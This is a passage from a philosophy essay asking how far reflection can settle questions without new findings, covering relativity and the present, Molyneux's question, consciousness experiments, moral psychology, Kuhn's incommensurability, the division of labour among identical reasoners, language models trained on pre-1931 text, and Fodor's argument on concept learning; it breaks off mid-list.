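Most people assume that a single present moment extends across the whole universe. Until 1905, both sides of the philosophical debate about time could take this for granted. Presentists hold that only the present is real, while eternalists hold that past, present and future events are equally real.

Einstein's special theory of relativity removed that assumption. It rests on two principles: the laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves at a steady speed, and light in empty space has the same speed for all of them. Suppose a lamp flashes in the middle of a moving train carriage. For a passenger, the light reaches both ends at the same time, because it covers equal distances at equal speeds. For someone on the platform, the light also travels at the same speed in both directions, but the rear wall is moving towards it and the front wall away from it, so it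 reaches the rear wall first. Both are right, because whether distant events are simultaneous depends on how the observer is moving.

If a woman walks at speed *v* towards a place at distance *d*, the events there that she counts as present are later than those a man sitting still counts as present. By his clocks, the difference is

*vd*/*c*².

For a place 10,000 kilometres away and a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, this is less than a billionth of a second, so nobody could have noticed it in daily life. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. Walking speed is about 4.7 billionths of the speed of light, and light takes 2.5 million years to get there, so the difference is

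(*v*/*c*) × (*d*/*c*) ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ × 2.5 million years ≈ 4 days.

The woman and the man therefore disagree by about four days about what is happening in Andromeda now, even as she walks past him.

C. W. Rietdijk, in 1966, and Hilary Putnam, in 1967, independently used this result to argue against an objective present. One version of the argument ignores the motion of the galaxies and imagines that Ruth is sitting on a bench on Earth while Sam, in Andromeda, walks towards her:

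1. Whatever is present is real. Sam's walk is in Ruth's present, so Sam is real.
2. Nobody's present is better than anybody else's. Ruth's dinner four days from now is in Sam's present, so it is real for Sam.
3. Whatever is real for someone who is real is simply real. Ruth's dinner is therefore real, although by her own reckoning she has not eaten it yet.

The same argument would work for any other event in Ruth's future, using people at other distances and speeds. Physics establishes only that Sam's present includes the dinner. The claims about what is real are bridging premises, which critics have attacked.

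Howard Stein replied in 1968 that an event is real only relative to a particular place and time. For Ruth on the bench now, the events that have already happened are those from which light could have reached her. Everyone who passes the bench at that moment agrees on which events these are, however they are moving. Ruth's dinner is not among them, so her future can still be open. Stein keeps the passage of time by giving up a present that extends across the universe, so on his view nothing that took place in Andromeda during the last 2.5 million years has happened yet relative to Ruth's here and now.

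Czerniawski (2020), in *Time and Physical Geometry*, thinks Stein made Putnam's argument too easy to dismiss. The standard replies fail if being real is a property that an event simply has or lacks, although Czerniawski still finds that the argument assumes too much. Ben-Yami, in *Causal Order, Temporal Order, and Becoming in Special Relativity*, objects to a different premise. Following Hans Reichenbach, he considers that people may partly choose by convention which distant events count as simultaneous, and such a convention could hardly determine what exists.

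A presentist can also say that there is one true present but that nobody can detect it, because motion distorts clocks and measuring rods in exactly the way that hides it. Experiments cannot rule this out, because it predicts the same results as Einstein's theory. William Craig has defended this position, but Balashov and Janssen, in *Presentism and Relativity*, argue that his case fails on many counts. Dorato (2008), in *Putnam on Time and Special Relativity*, concludes that the dispute comes down to people's different practical attitudes towards the past, present and future, rather than to what exists.

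Einstein gave philosophy some of the credit for special relativity. In a 1915 letter quoted by Sinhababu (2022), he wrote that he had avidly studied Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* shortly before the discovery, and that he might well have missed the solution without reading such philosophy. In 1949 he also credited the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach. Norton (2004), in *How Hume and Mach Helped Einstein Find Special Relativity*, argues that Einstein was helped by their general account of concepts rather than their beliefs about time. On this account, concepts that represent the physical world must be grounded in experience, and anything beyond this is a fiction. Mach wanted to get rid of such fictions, and Hume at best tolerated them. Einstein decided that people may define them as they like, as long as they don't introduce false assumptions, and he applied this to the idea that distant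 events happen at the same time.

Hume's book came out in 1739, so by 1905 this way of thinking about concepts had been available for 166 years. Unlike Hume, Einstein also had a theory of electricity and magnetism that gave light a fixed speed, and physicists had repeatedly failed to detect the Earth's motion through the medium they thought carried light. Without those results, he would have had little reason to make what philosophers often describe as a change of framework.

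Reflection could still have come close to relativity. In 1910 the physicist Vladimir Ignatowski derived its equations mostly from symmetry assumptions, such as that space is the same in every direction. His derivation leaves open the value of one number, a speed that is the same for everyone. If that speed is infinite, *vd*/*c*² is zero and everyone shares a single present, as Newton believed, but if it is finite, they don't. Finding out which is true requires a measurement.

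### Molyneux's question

In 1688 the Irish natural philosopher William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a man born blind, who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell which was which just by looking if he gained his sight. Both men thought he could not. Empiricists like Locke held that people learn from experience how the look of a shape goes with its feel. If the man succeeded at once, that would suggest people have an innate idea of shape shared by sight and touch.

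A proper test needs people born with curable blindness who are old enough to follow instructions. Such people are very rare in rich countries, where doctors treat such blindness in infancy. In 2011 Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues published a test of five children aged 8 to 17, whom they found through a project that treats blind children in India. Four had been born with dense cataracts and one with clouded corneas. Before surgery, they could do little more than tell light from dark.

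Within two days of the operation, each child felt or saw a simple solid shape, similar to a toy block, and then had to pick it out from a pair. The shapes were large enough for the children's still blurry vision. On average, the children chose correctly 98 percent of the time when they felt both the first shape and the pair, and 92 percent when they saw both. When they felt the first shape and saw the pair, they were right only 58 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

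Three of the children repeated this last test with new shapes between five days and about five months later. They had received no training, but Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* reports that they now chose correctly about 80 percent of the time. The neuroscientist Alvaro Pascual-Leone told reporters that the improvement was too fast for the brain to have rewired itself much, so the children already had some basis for the skill.

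Held and colleagues concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question is probably no. Their conclusion assumes that the children failed because they had no connection between sight and touch, not because they could not yet see the shapes properly. Critics doubt this assumption. A child can match two views of a block by comparing corners and edges in a flat image, so the 92 percent score does not show that the children saw solid shapes. Held and colleagues thought it less likely that the children had simply learned to see in three dimensions, because other newly sighted people had taken months to learn to pick out objects in a scene.

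Waiting until the children see better might not help. If people learn to see solid shapes by looking at things while they handle them, anyone who sees well enough for a fair test has already learned the connection the test is meant to detect. Experiments with newborns avoid some of these problems. A few researchers have reported that newborns can recognize by sight an object they have only felt, but others have struggled to repeat the result.

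The experiment answers Molyneux's question fairly well if the question is about what such a person could do in practice. Philosophers had argued about it for more than three centuries but could not settle it by arguing. Whether people have an innate idea of shape is still open, but it has become a more precise question about what the children learned in those few days.

### Two theories of consciousness

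Scientists have proposed many theories of how the brain produces conscious experience, and the support for each has often depended on how researchers designed their experiments. In a large collaboration called Cogitate, supporters of two rival theories and researchers who favoured neither agreed in advance on a test. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), which Chalmers co-authored, reports the results.

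According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and the network responsible is probably at the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain suddenly amplifies information about it and broadcasts it widely. Its supporters call this amplification ignition and expect the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to be essential.

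The researchers showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols that resembled letters. Each image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and showed its subject from the front, the left or the right. Participants watched for particular targets, so the researchers could distinguish seeing an image from using it for a task. They measured brain activity in 120 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood, in 102 with magnetic sensors outside the head, and in 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

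| What the researchers looked for | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what a person sees | Best at the back; adding the front does not help | The front as well | Both regions revealed faces versus objects; the front revealed little about orientation |
| Activity while an image stays visible | Lasts as long as the image | Bursts at the front when the image appears and disappears | Some sites at the back tracked duration; the front responded only when the image appeared |
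| Coordination between areas | Sustained, within the back | Brief, between front and back | The agreed measure supported neither theory |

The missing second burst of activity, or ignition, is the most serious problem for workspace theory. When an image vanishes, the person becomes conscious of a blank screen, so the theory predicts another ignition. None of 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pattern, although many responded strongly when the image appeared. Integrated information theory's worst result was the lack of sustained coordination at the back of the brain. This result is somewhat weakened because only a few electrodes recorded from the earliest visual areas. A second measure, which the researchers had not planned as the main test, showed brief links between the front and the back.

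Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence. Supporters of integrated information theory take the results as evidence that areas at the back of the brain are enough for consciousness, though they admit that their third prediction failed. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper, states that neither central prediction survived intact and that the lessons about measurement matter more than the lessons about the theories. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, have planned tests of the same theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from single neurons more freely.

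The results bear on the theories only through claims about where in the brain each process happens. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could change those claims and keep the mathematical core of their theory. The results bear even less directly on the mind–body problem, because a dualist could accept either theory, as in Chalmers's example of pain. Reflection alone could not have revealed that the prefrontal cortex stays quiet when a picture disappears, but knowing this does not help anyone decide between dualism and physicalism.

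### Brain scans and moral judgment

Most people think it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies treating the cases differently. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), Greene and colleagues asked instead what causes people to judge them differently.

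In each of two experiments, nine people had their brains scanned while they responded to 60 dilemmas. Some dilemmas involved "up close and personal" harm, such as pushing the stranger. Others were moral but less personal, such as keeping money from a lost wallet, and the rest were not moral dilemmas, such as choosing between a bus and a train. The personal dilemmas produced more activity than the others in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion. People who approved of the personal harm took longer to answer (6.8 seconds on average, compared with 5.0 for those who disapproved), as if they had to overcome an emotional reaction.

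The timing result did not hold up. Some of the dilemmas had an obvious answer, such as whether a young architect may push his unpleasant boss off a building, and almost everyone quickly said no. When the researchers later excluded these cases, they found no reliable difference in response times. Greene has accepted that the original timing data do not support his theory, but he points to a 2008 experiment in which a distracting task slowed only the judgments that favoured saving more lives.

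Greene and colleagues said in 2001 that they had not shown any judgment to be right or wrong. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer later went further. They argued that the research gives people reason to distrust deontological judgments, which forbid certain acts even when those acts would do more good, but not consequentialist ones, which look only at the results. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, states their best argument roughly as follows:

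1. The emotional process behind deontological judgments responds to how personal a harm is.
2. How personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
3. So deontological judgments respond to something morally irrelevant, and people should not trust them.

Berker objects that the argument doesn't depend on the brain scans, because it is just as strong without the word "emotional" in its first step. The second step is a moral judgment that people have to reach by reflection, and a deontologist can answer it with another, for example that consequentialist judgments wrongly ignore the difference between one person's life and another's. He also doubts the first step. In a case that Frances Kamm invented, five people are sitting on a giant turntable, and someone can push it to swing them out of the trolley's path, but it will then crush a bystander. Kamm thinks pushing it is permissible, although the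 harm is as personal as in the footbridge case.

In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, which he calls a work in progress, Greene (2010) agrees that nobody can derive a moral conclusion from science alone, but he argues that science can help support one. Researchers have found that a defendant's race affects jury decisions in death penalty cases. Combined with the moral premise that race ought to make no difference, this finding implies that some of those decisions are unfair. The premise does not come from research, but nobody would be entitled to the conclusion without the research.

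Greene is right about juries, and his example also shows why reflection is not enough. A juror who sincerely asks herself whether race influenced her may say no and be wrong. But research on juries changes minds because nearly everyone already accepts that race should not influence jurors, whereas deontologists and consequentialists disagree about which features of the footbridge case matter. Berker is right about the scans, since the argument depends on which features people respond to, and researchers can find that out by varying the stories and asking for judgments. Greene accepts that his argument depends on psychology in general and that brain imaging is one of several sources of evidence. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014), he still maintains that a better understanding of moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism.

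### Evolution and moral truth

Greene's research concerns some moral judgments, but Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) raises a problem for all of them. Street argues against realism, the view that some things are good, or some acts right, regardless of what anyone values or would value after reflection.

Street starts from the claim that natural selection strongly influenced what people value. People almost everywhere think they have greater obligations to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Ancestors with the opposite tendencies would have left fewer descendants. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might feel they should kill other males' young, and humans' considered moral views would probably be different too. Street calls her evolutionary claims speculative and argues for what follows if they are roughly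 right.

Realists then have to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent moral truth. If there is no relation, people's values would be right only by an enormous coincidence, like reaching Bermuda by letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If there is a relation, the obvious one is that recognizing moral truths helped people's ancestors survive. Street considers this a poor scientific hypothesis. People who value their children look after them, which helps the children survive whether or not the value judgment is true, so moral truths add nothing to the explanation.

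A realist might answer that people have had thousands of years to reflect on their values and correct them. Street replies that people can assess a value judgment only by relying on other value judgments, together with facts about the world. If evolution distorted the judgments they started with, the judgments they use to make corrections are distorted as well. So if realism is true and evolution did not track the moral truth, Christiano's copies of Hugh could reflect and consult one another indefinitely and settle on a stable set of answers without getting closer to the right ones.

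Street concludes that people should give up realism. On one alternative she describes, what people have reason to do depends on what they would judge in reflective equilibrium. If that is correct, there is no independent truth for them to miss, and further reflection is exactly what they need. How much reflection can achieve in ethics thus depends partly on what moral truth is, which philosophers have not settled.

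Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism by considering two cases. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, then evolution, which led people to value pleasure and avoid pain, also led them to roughly correct beliefs. If not, people are badly mistaken about value, and realists should accept that. Skarsaune argues that Street's dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about in either case. But his reply does not help anyone find out which case is the actual one, and a realist who wanted to show that her values are correct would have to rely on those same values. *Darwinian Normative Skepticism* argues that the two most popular replies to Street are both problematic.

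Philosophers before Darwin could have made a similar argument by imagining that people's values came from a source unrelated to the truth, but realists could have dismissed that as a mere possibility. Evolutionary biology makes it a serious claim about where human values came from, and realists now have to explain why that origin does not undermine their view.

### What the findings settled

| Question | Effect of the findings |
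|---|---|
| Do all observers measure the same present? | Settled: no |
| Can newly sighted people match felt shapes to seen ones at once? | Probably settled: no |
| Are future events already real? | Reshaped |
| Do sight and touch share an innate idea of shape? | Reshaped |
| Are there moral truths independent of what people value? | Reshaped |
| How is conscious experience related to the physical brain? | Left where it was |
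| Is it wrong to push the stranger off the footbridge? | Left where it was |

Findings settled a question when people disagreed about a matter of fact and agreed on what would count as an answer. When the premise linking the finding to the conclusion was as controversial as the conclusion, as in the footbridge case, people could accept the finding and keep their opinions. Other findings fell between these cases, changing a question without settling it. Presentists now have to say whose present they mean, or argue for one that nobody can detect, and moral realists have to account for the origin of human values.

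Reflection alone could have produced most of these arguments in conditional form, but not the findings they use: the finite speed that all observers share, the children's scores, the missing burst in the prefrontal cortex, the effect of race on juries and the evolutionary history of human values. Ignatowski's derivation covers both a finite and an infinite speed, and Locke and Molyneux knew in the seventeenth century what each answer to their question would suggest. People with unlimited time but no laboratory could work out many such conditionals, but they would first need to think of the possibilities. Nobody seems to have doubted that distant events share a single present until physicists had trouble explaining how light behaves.

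## Whether reasoners can argue their way out of their framework

Before 1905, the idea of a single present was part of people's framework, the concepts, standards and standing assumptions a group uses to ask questions and judge answers. If people always reflect inside some framework, more reflection might improve their answers to its questions but never lead them to a different framework. Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, gave the best-known reasons for this worry in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962).

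### Kuhn's account of scientific change

Kuhn called the framework of a mature science a paradigm. Students learn it by working through standard problems, and most then spend their careers on what he called normal science. They measure things more accurately and apply the theory to new cases, but they don't question its basic assumptions. When they get results the theory cannot explain, they usually set these anomalies aside, which is sensible because someone often explains them later. If serious anomalies accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a revolution follows if a rival replaces the paradigm. Normal science then resumes under the new one.

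Kuhn called the old and new paradigms incommensurable, a term from geometry. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Kuhn thought that two paradigms similarly lack a shared language or standard for fully translating or comparing them. He later stressed that people can still compare them in part, and that he had never meant to call science irrational.

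### Phlogiston and oxygen

One of Kuhn's main examples is a change in chemistry. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) reports that almost every chemist in Europe favoured the phlogiston theory in 1774, and that chemists had abandoned it by 1804. The theory held that anything that can burn contains a substance called phlogiston, which escapes into the air during burning. It also held that a heated metal loses phlogiston and turns into a powder called a calx. Antoine Lavoisier argued instead that burning substances and heated metals take in oxygen from the air, so the metal is an element and the calx is a compound.

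Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury with a burning lens and obtained mercury and a gas in which things burned unusually well. He reasoned that the calx had absorbed phlogiston to become a metal, so the gas must be air that had lost its phlogiston, or "dephlogisticated air". He thought things burned well in it because it could absorb more phlogiston. Lavoisier thought the calx had released oxygen.

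The two theories are incommensurable in meaning, standards and observation. Their terms differ in meaning because Priestley took air to be a single element that could hold more or less phlogiston, while Lavoisier took it to be a mixture of gases. In Lavoisier's chemistry, "dephlogisticated air" would mean air with a nonexistent substance removed.

Phlogiston theorists and Lavoisier also had different standards for what a chemical theory should explain. Phlogiston theorists could explain why metals share their metallic properties, since they believed all metals contain phlogiston. Lavoisier couldn't explain this, because he thought metals were separate elements with no common ingredient. He thought it was more important to explain why metals get heavier when they turn into calxes, which was hard to do with phlogiston.

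Kuhn claimed that training affects what scientists perceive, so that Priestley saw dephlogisticated air where Lavoisier saw oxygen. He compared the change to the way a drawing can suddenly switch from looking like a duck to looking like a rabbit. This claim is the weakest of the three in this case, because both men could agree that mercury had formed and that things burned better in the new gas.

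### The limit on deliberation

Suppose a group of phlogiston chemists has unlimited time to argue about Lavoisier's theory but no laboratory. They judge it by their own standards, including that a good theory must explain what metals have in common. Lavoisier's theory fails that test, so careful argument may only make them more confident in rejecting it. If Lavoisier's followers reason equally well from their own standards, each side can justify its theory to itself but not to the other.

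Kuhn's later account of standards allows argument a larger role. He still held that there is "no neutral algorithm for theory choice", but he thought scientists share values such as accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. They disagree because they weigh these values differently. A phlogiston chemist who came to care more about accuracy and less about scope could therefore argue himself out of the theory.

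Differences in meaning could impose a stricter limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* explains that in his later work Kuhn thought some statements can be made and understood only after someone has introduced a new theory. People cannot weigh the arguments for a theory they cannot state. In Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, the sun is a planet and the Earth is not, so "planets orbit the sun" is incoherent rather than false.

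Copernicus learned Ptolemy's astronomy and still left it, so frameworks do not trap everyone. On Kuhn's account, anomalies make people look for an alternative, and in chemistry these came from experiments. Reflection can produce anomalies too. Bertrand used only geometry to find that the accepted definition of probability gave three answers to one question. But without a laboratory, the phlogiston chemists would have had far fewer anomalies.

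### Davidson and Kitcher on translation

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that the idea of radically different frameworks makes no sense. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) treats people as sharing a framework if they can translate one another's languages. Two people would then have completely different frameworks only if neither could translate anything important that the other said. Each would have to say mostly true things in a language the other could not translate.

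Davidson argues that nobody can make sense of a language whose sentences are mostly true but untranslatable. To say when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true, an English speaker has to say that it is true if and only if snow is white, which translates it. People don't understand truth in a language independently of translation, so they could never have grounds to call an untranslatable set of sounds mostly true.

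Davidson then considers languages that people can translate only in part. Suppose a man with good eyesight looks at a ketch, a two-masted boat, and admires the "handsome yawl". A yawl is a similar boat with its rear mast further back. His friend will probably conclude that he uses the word differently, not that he is wrong about where the mast is. Davidson thinks all interpretation works like this. People have to assume that a speaker is right about most things before they can work out what the speaker means. When some disagreement remains, no general principle determines whether it is about concepts or beliefs. Davidson suggests that Kuhn's rival scientists may be "only words apart".

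Davidson has a good argument against frameworks that are completely sealed off from one another. But his interpreter can listen to both sides, while someone who only reflects has no speaker of the new language to interpret. He also sets aside cases in which translation works better in one direction than the other, which are the cases that matter here. Chemists today can explain what Priestley meant, but no chemist in 1770 could have explained what Lavoisier would later mean. Davidson accepts that one new idea, such as relativity's account of simultaneity, can transform a whole science.

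Kitcher replied to Kuhn more directly, by showing how to translate the terms of phlogiston theory one use at a time. When Priestley described the gas in his vessel as good to breathe, "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen, and what he said was true. When he used the same term to mean air that had lost its phlogiston, it referred to nothing.

Sankey objects in *Translation Failure Between Theories* that this is not really translation. A French translator can render "bank" as either *rive* or *banque* because the English word has two unrelated meanings, but Priestley's term had only one. He believed that the gas in his vessel was the substance his theory described, and a translation that uses one word for the gas and another for the substance loses that belief. Sankey is probably right, but he accepts that chemists can compare the theories anyway, because "oxygen" and "dephlogisticated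 air" sometimes pick out the same gas. People deciding between theories need to compare them more than they need a perfect translation.

Kitcher also thinks that evidence eventually settled the dispute. According to *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, he grants that neither theory clearly fitted the evidence better at first, but argues that phlogiston theorists could not deal with the findings of the 1780s. If he is right, chemists shared enough standards for argument to work, but they needed new experiments to argue about.

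### Learning a second language

Kuhn came to agree that people can understand a framework other than their own. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he writes that speakers of one language can, with enough imagination and effort, understand anything said in another. They do this by learning the other language, not by translating it, and end up bilingual.

Kuhn's main example is how students learn what Newton meant by "force". Children tend to think that a thrown ball needs a force to keep it moving, but that a falling stone or a spinning top moves by itself. In Newton's physics, forces act in all three cases, and only an object moving in a straight line at constant speed needs none. Kuhn remembered a lecturer who slid a block of ice across a sheet of glass to help students give up the old intuition. Students rarely learn the term from a definition. They see several examples together with laws such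 as "force equals mass times acceleration", from which they also learn what "mass" means, so they learn the words and the physics at the same time.

In Kuhn's account, someone who already knows how to use the new terms provides the examples. Newton had no such teacher, so the comparison with language learning explains how people can follow a pioneer into a new framework, but not how the pioneer got there. A group whose members all know only the old physics also has nobody who can teach the new one.

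### How philosophers prepare the next framework

Michael Friedman has tried to explain how pioneers are able to leave their framework. Kant thought that science depends on fixed principles, including Euclid's geometry, that people know without experience. In *Dynamics of Reason* (2001), Friedman agrees that a science needs such principles but thinks they can change. Scientists use these principles to work out what a theory predicts, so they cannot test the principles as they test an ordinary claim. In *Kant, Kuhn, and the Rationality of Science*, Friedman argues that when the principles are in doubt, philosophical reflection on them gives supporters of rival paradigms something they can discuss together.

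Friedman's main example is Einstein. Corfield explains in *Friedman's Dynamics of Reason* that Hermann von Helmholtz, Heinrich Hertz and Henri Poincaré had already examined the basic principles of their sciences, which gave Einstein new options to consider. After a revolution, scientists can also show that the old theory is approximately correct within the new one. Newton's physics, for example, gives nearly the same results as relativity for objects that move much more slowly than light.

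Friedman makes a good case that reflection helps people leave a framework, which fits with Einstein crediting Hume and Mach. His argument gives less support to the idea that reflection is enough by itself. Corfield points out that the earlier debates followed revolutionary changes in geometry by Bernhard Riemann and others, so the philosophers had new mathematics to reflect on. Einstein also had measurements that the older physics could not easily explain. Friedman may only have explained how scientists come to change frameworks, without showing that they are right to do so.

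### What identical copies change

In Kuhn's history, different theories survive because people hold different opinions, but every node in HCH is a copy of the same person, with the same education and hunches.

Kitcher's 1990 paper shows why this could matter. He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that the photographs are more promising, so they all work on those. But only model-building can succeed, so the community never finds the answer, even though each chemist made a reasonable choice.

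In one version of the model, if *n* people use a method, their chance of success is

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers and *k* is how quickly extra workers help. Suppose there are ten chemists, *k* is 0.3, and *p* is 60 percent for the photographs and 30 percent for the models. Kitcher assumes that at most one method will work, so the community's chance is the sum of the two.

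| How the chemists choose | Photographs | Models | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use the more promising method | 10 | 0 | 57% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 8 | 2 | 68% |
| Best possible division | 6 | 4 | 71% |

The selfish chemists do better than the high-minded ones because they avoid crowded methods. Each member of the winning team is equally likely to get the prize, so when all ten use photographs, each has a 5.7 percent chance of winning it, but the first to switch to models has a 7.8 percent chance.

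All ten copies of Hugh would judge the photographs more promising, so each would study them if it chose alone. A prize would not help much, because copies who decide at the same moment with the same information would all switch or all stay, whereas the chemists in Kitcher's model switch one at a time after seeing what others are doing. The copies could avoid this by choosing at random, but it would be simpler for one node to assign six copies to study photographs and four to build models. Kitcher calls scientists altruistically rational if they will pursue a theory they consider inferior for the good of the community, and copies who share Hugh's goals should be more willing to do this than rivals competing for a prize.

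Assigned roles help only with methods that Hugh has thought of and takes seriously. The model starts with a list of methods and their prospects, and does not include where new methods come from. In the example, if Hugh put the chance that models would work below about 3 percent, his best plan by that estimate would assign nobody to them. If the estimate is wrong, all his copies have made the same mistake.

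Human communities often include someone who disagrees. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway, and they were right. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* reviews several models, including Kitcher's, and finds that many of the benefits of dividing research come from differences between the researchers.

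The model's exact numbers are less reliable than its general point. Ryan Muldoon and a colleague argue on the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* page that small changes to two of the model's assumptions make it behave quite differently.

### Language models that have read only old texts

AI researchers have started to test whether a reasoner can get beyond the ideas of its time. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed what The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* calls an "Einstein Test". Researchers would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version. Developers would submit their system's design and training procedure before a committee chose a historical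 breakthrough for the test, so that they could not build the system to suit one particular discovery.

Passing Hassabis's test would not show that a system had left Newton's framework unaided, because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and his idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Riemann's geometry was also more than fifty years old by then.

No model trained on old text had come close to a breakthrough like Einstein's by September 2026. The journalist Zhang Jiaxin (2026) describes one such model, Machina Mirabilis, in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained it on text from before 1900, then described experimental results to it, including some that had led physicists to quantum theory, and gave it the elevator thought experiment that had helped Einstein. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent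 pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it did not develop the suggestion, and most of its answers merely imitated the physics writing of the period.

Talkie, one of the largest such models, has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on English text published before 1931, and tested whether models of this kind could write computer programs when given a few examples. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved only some very simple ones. In the most interesting solution, a model given a program that encodes a message by shifting its letters produced the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. But the examples had already introduced the model to programming, so the test resembles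 Kuhn's physics lessons more than Newton's invention.

Later knowledge can also leak into the training data through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested a model with a 1913 cutoff on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, measuring its surprise at each one and whether it could recall it. However, greater surprise at later events does not prove a clean cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model, reports that surprise at events after 1840 also rose in models of older text without that cutoff.

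Telling a modern model to forget what it knows is no substitute, because this does not reliably remove later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much that knowledge can matter. A model with 20 billion parameters read pairs of rival explanations from three historical episodes and two invented ones, and had to pick the explanation that reinterpreted the subject. It was right 87 percent of the time with the real names but only 48 percent with replacement names, about as good as guessing. The exception was relativity, which the model always got right because it could recognize the formula whatever the symbols were called.

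Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models will not pass such tests by becoming larger. In his view, they are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at proving what follows from given assumptions, but they cannot leap to new assumptions when there is little data. His evidence is a study of how Einstein worked, which better supports the claim that discovery can require such a leap than the claim that language models can never make one. A result from May 2026 counts somewhat against his view. An AI system disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Zhang reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions.

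The strongest models were trained on text about relativity, and the models trained without it are much weaker, so their failures so far could reflect a lack of ability rather than a limit set by the old framework. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of historical text. They expect that to be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would still be far behind the best models of 2026.

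## Whether new concepts can be built from old ones

A thinker who has only the concepts of her time must build new ones from them or get new ones some other way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a fundamentally new concept, because learning only selects among ideas the mind could already express.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor's argument, which he first published in 1975, is about expressive power, the range of things a language or system of thought can state at all, whatever the length needed. In outline:

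1. People learn a concept by forming hypotheses about what it covers and testing them against evidence.
2. They can form hypotheses only out of concepts they already have.
3. The correct hypothesis has to express exactly what the new concept expresses.
4. So anyone who can learn a concept could already express it, and learning never adds expressive power.

*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) illustrates the argument with a typical laboratory task, in which people work out from examples that a "dax" is anything small or red by combining the concepts *small*, *red* and *or*. Someone without the concept *red* could not form this hypothesis, so she could not confirm it. Fodor accepted that people might acquire concepts in other ways, such as from a blow to the head, but he did not count that as learning because the experience gives them no reason to form the concept.

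In 1981 Fodor concluded that most concepts, even *carburettor*, must be innate. *Purple accordion* clearly has parts, but attempts to define most everyday words in simpler terms had failed, as they did with "knowledge". He inferred that most concepts have no parts from which a learner could assemble them, though he admitted that he was "not convinced" himself. By 2008 he held that people cannot learn even *green or triangular*, because learning it would mean testing a hypothesis that already uses the concept.

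If Fodor was right, and if ancient Athenians had the same kind of minds as people today, then Plato was born able to express everything Turing later thought. That would remove one reason to doubt that reflection is enough, but it would not explain how Plato could have found Turing's concept among all the others he could express.

### Learning words before their meanings

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey argues that some learning does not consist of testing hypotheses, and that people can make new concepts other than by combining old ones. For example, an animal that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food learns to avoid it without choosing between hypotheses. Her main example is how children learn to count. *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) summarizes this example from her 2009 book.

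Carey thinks infants start with some concepts, including a limited grasp of number. They can keep track of a few crackers in each of two buckets, and use this to choose which bucket to crawl to. They can also estimate larger quantities. But neither ability lets them think of exactly seven things. Children get further by a process Carey calls Quinian bootstrapping, after W. V. O. Quine. *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* outlines the steps:

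1. Children memorize the first few number words as a meaningless list, like "eeny, meeny, miny, moe".
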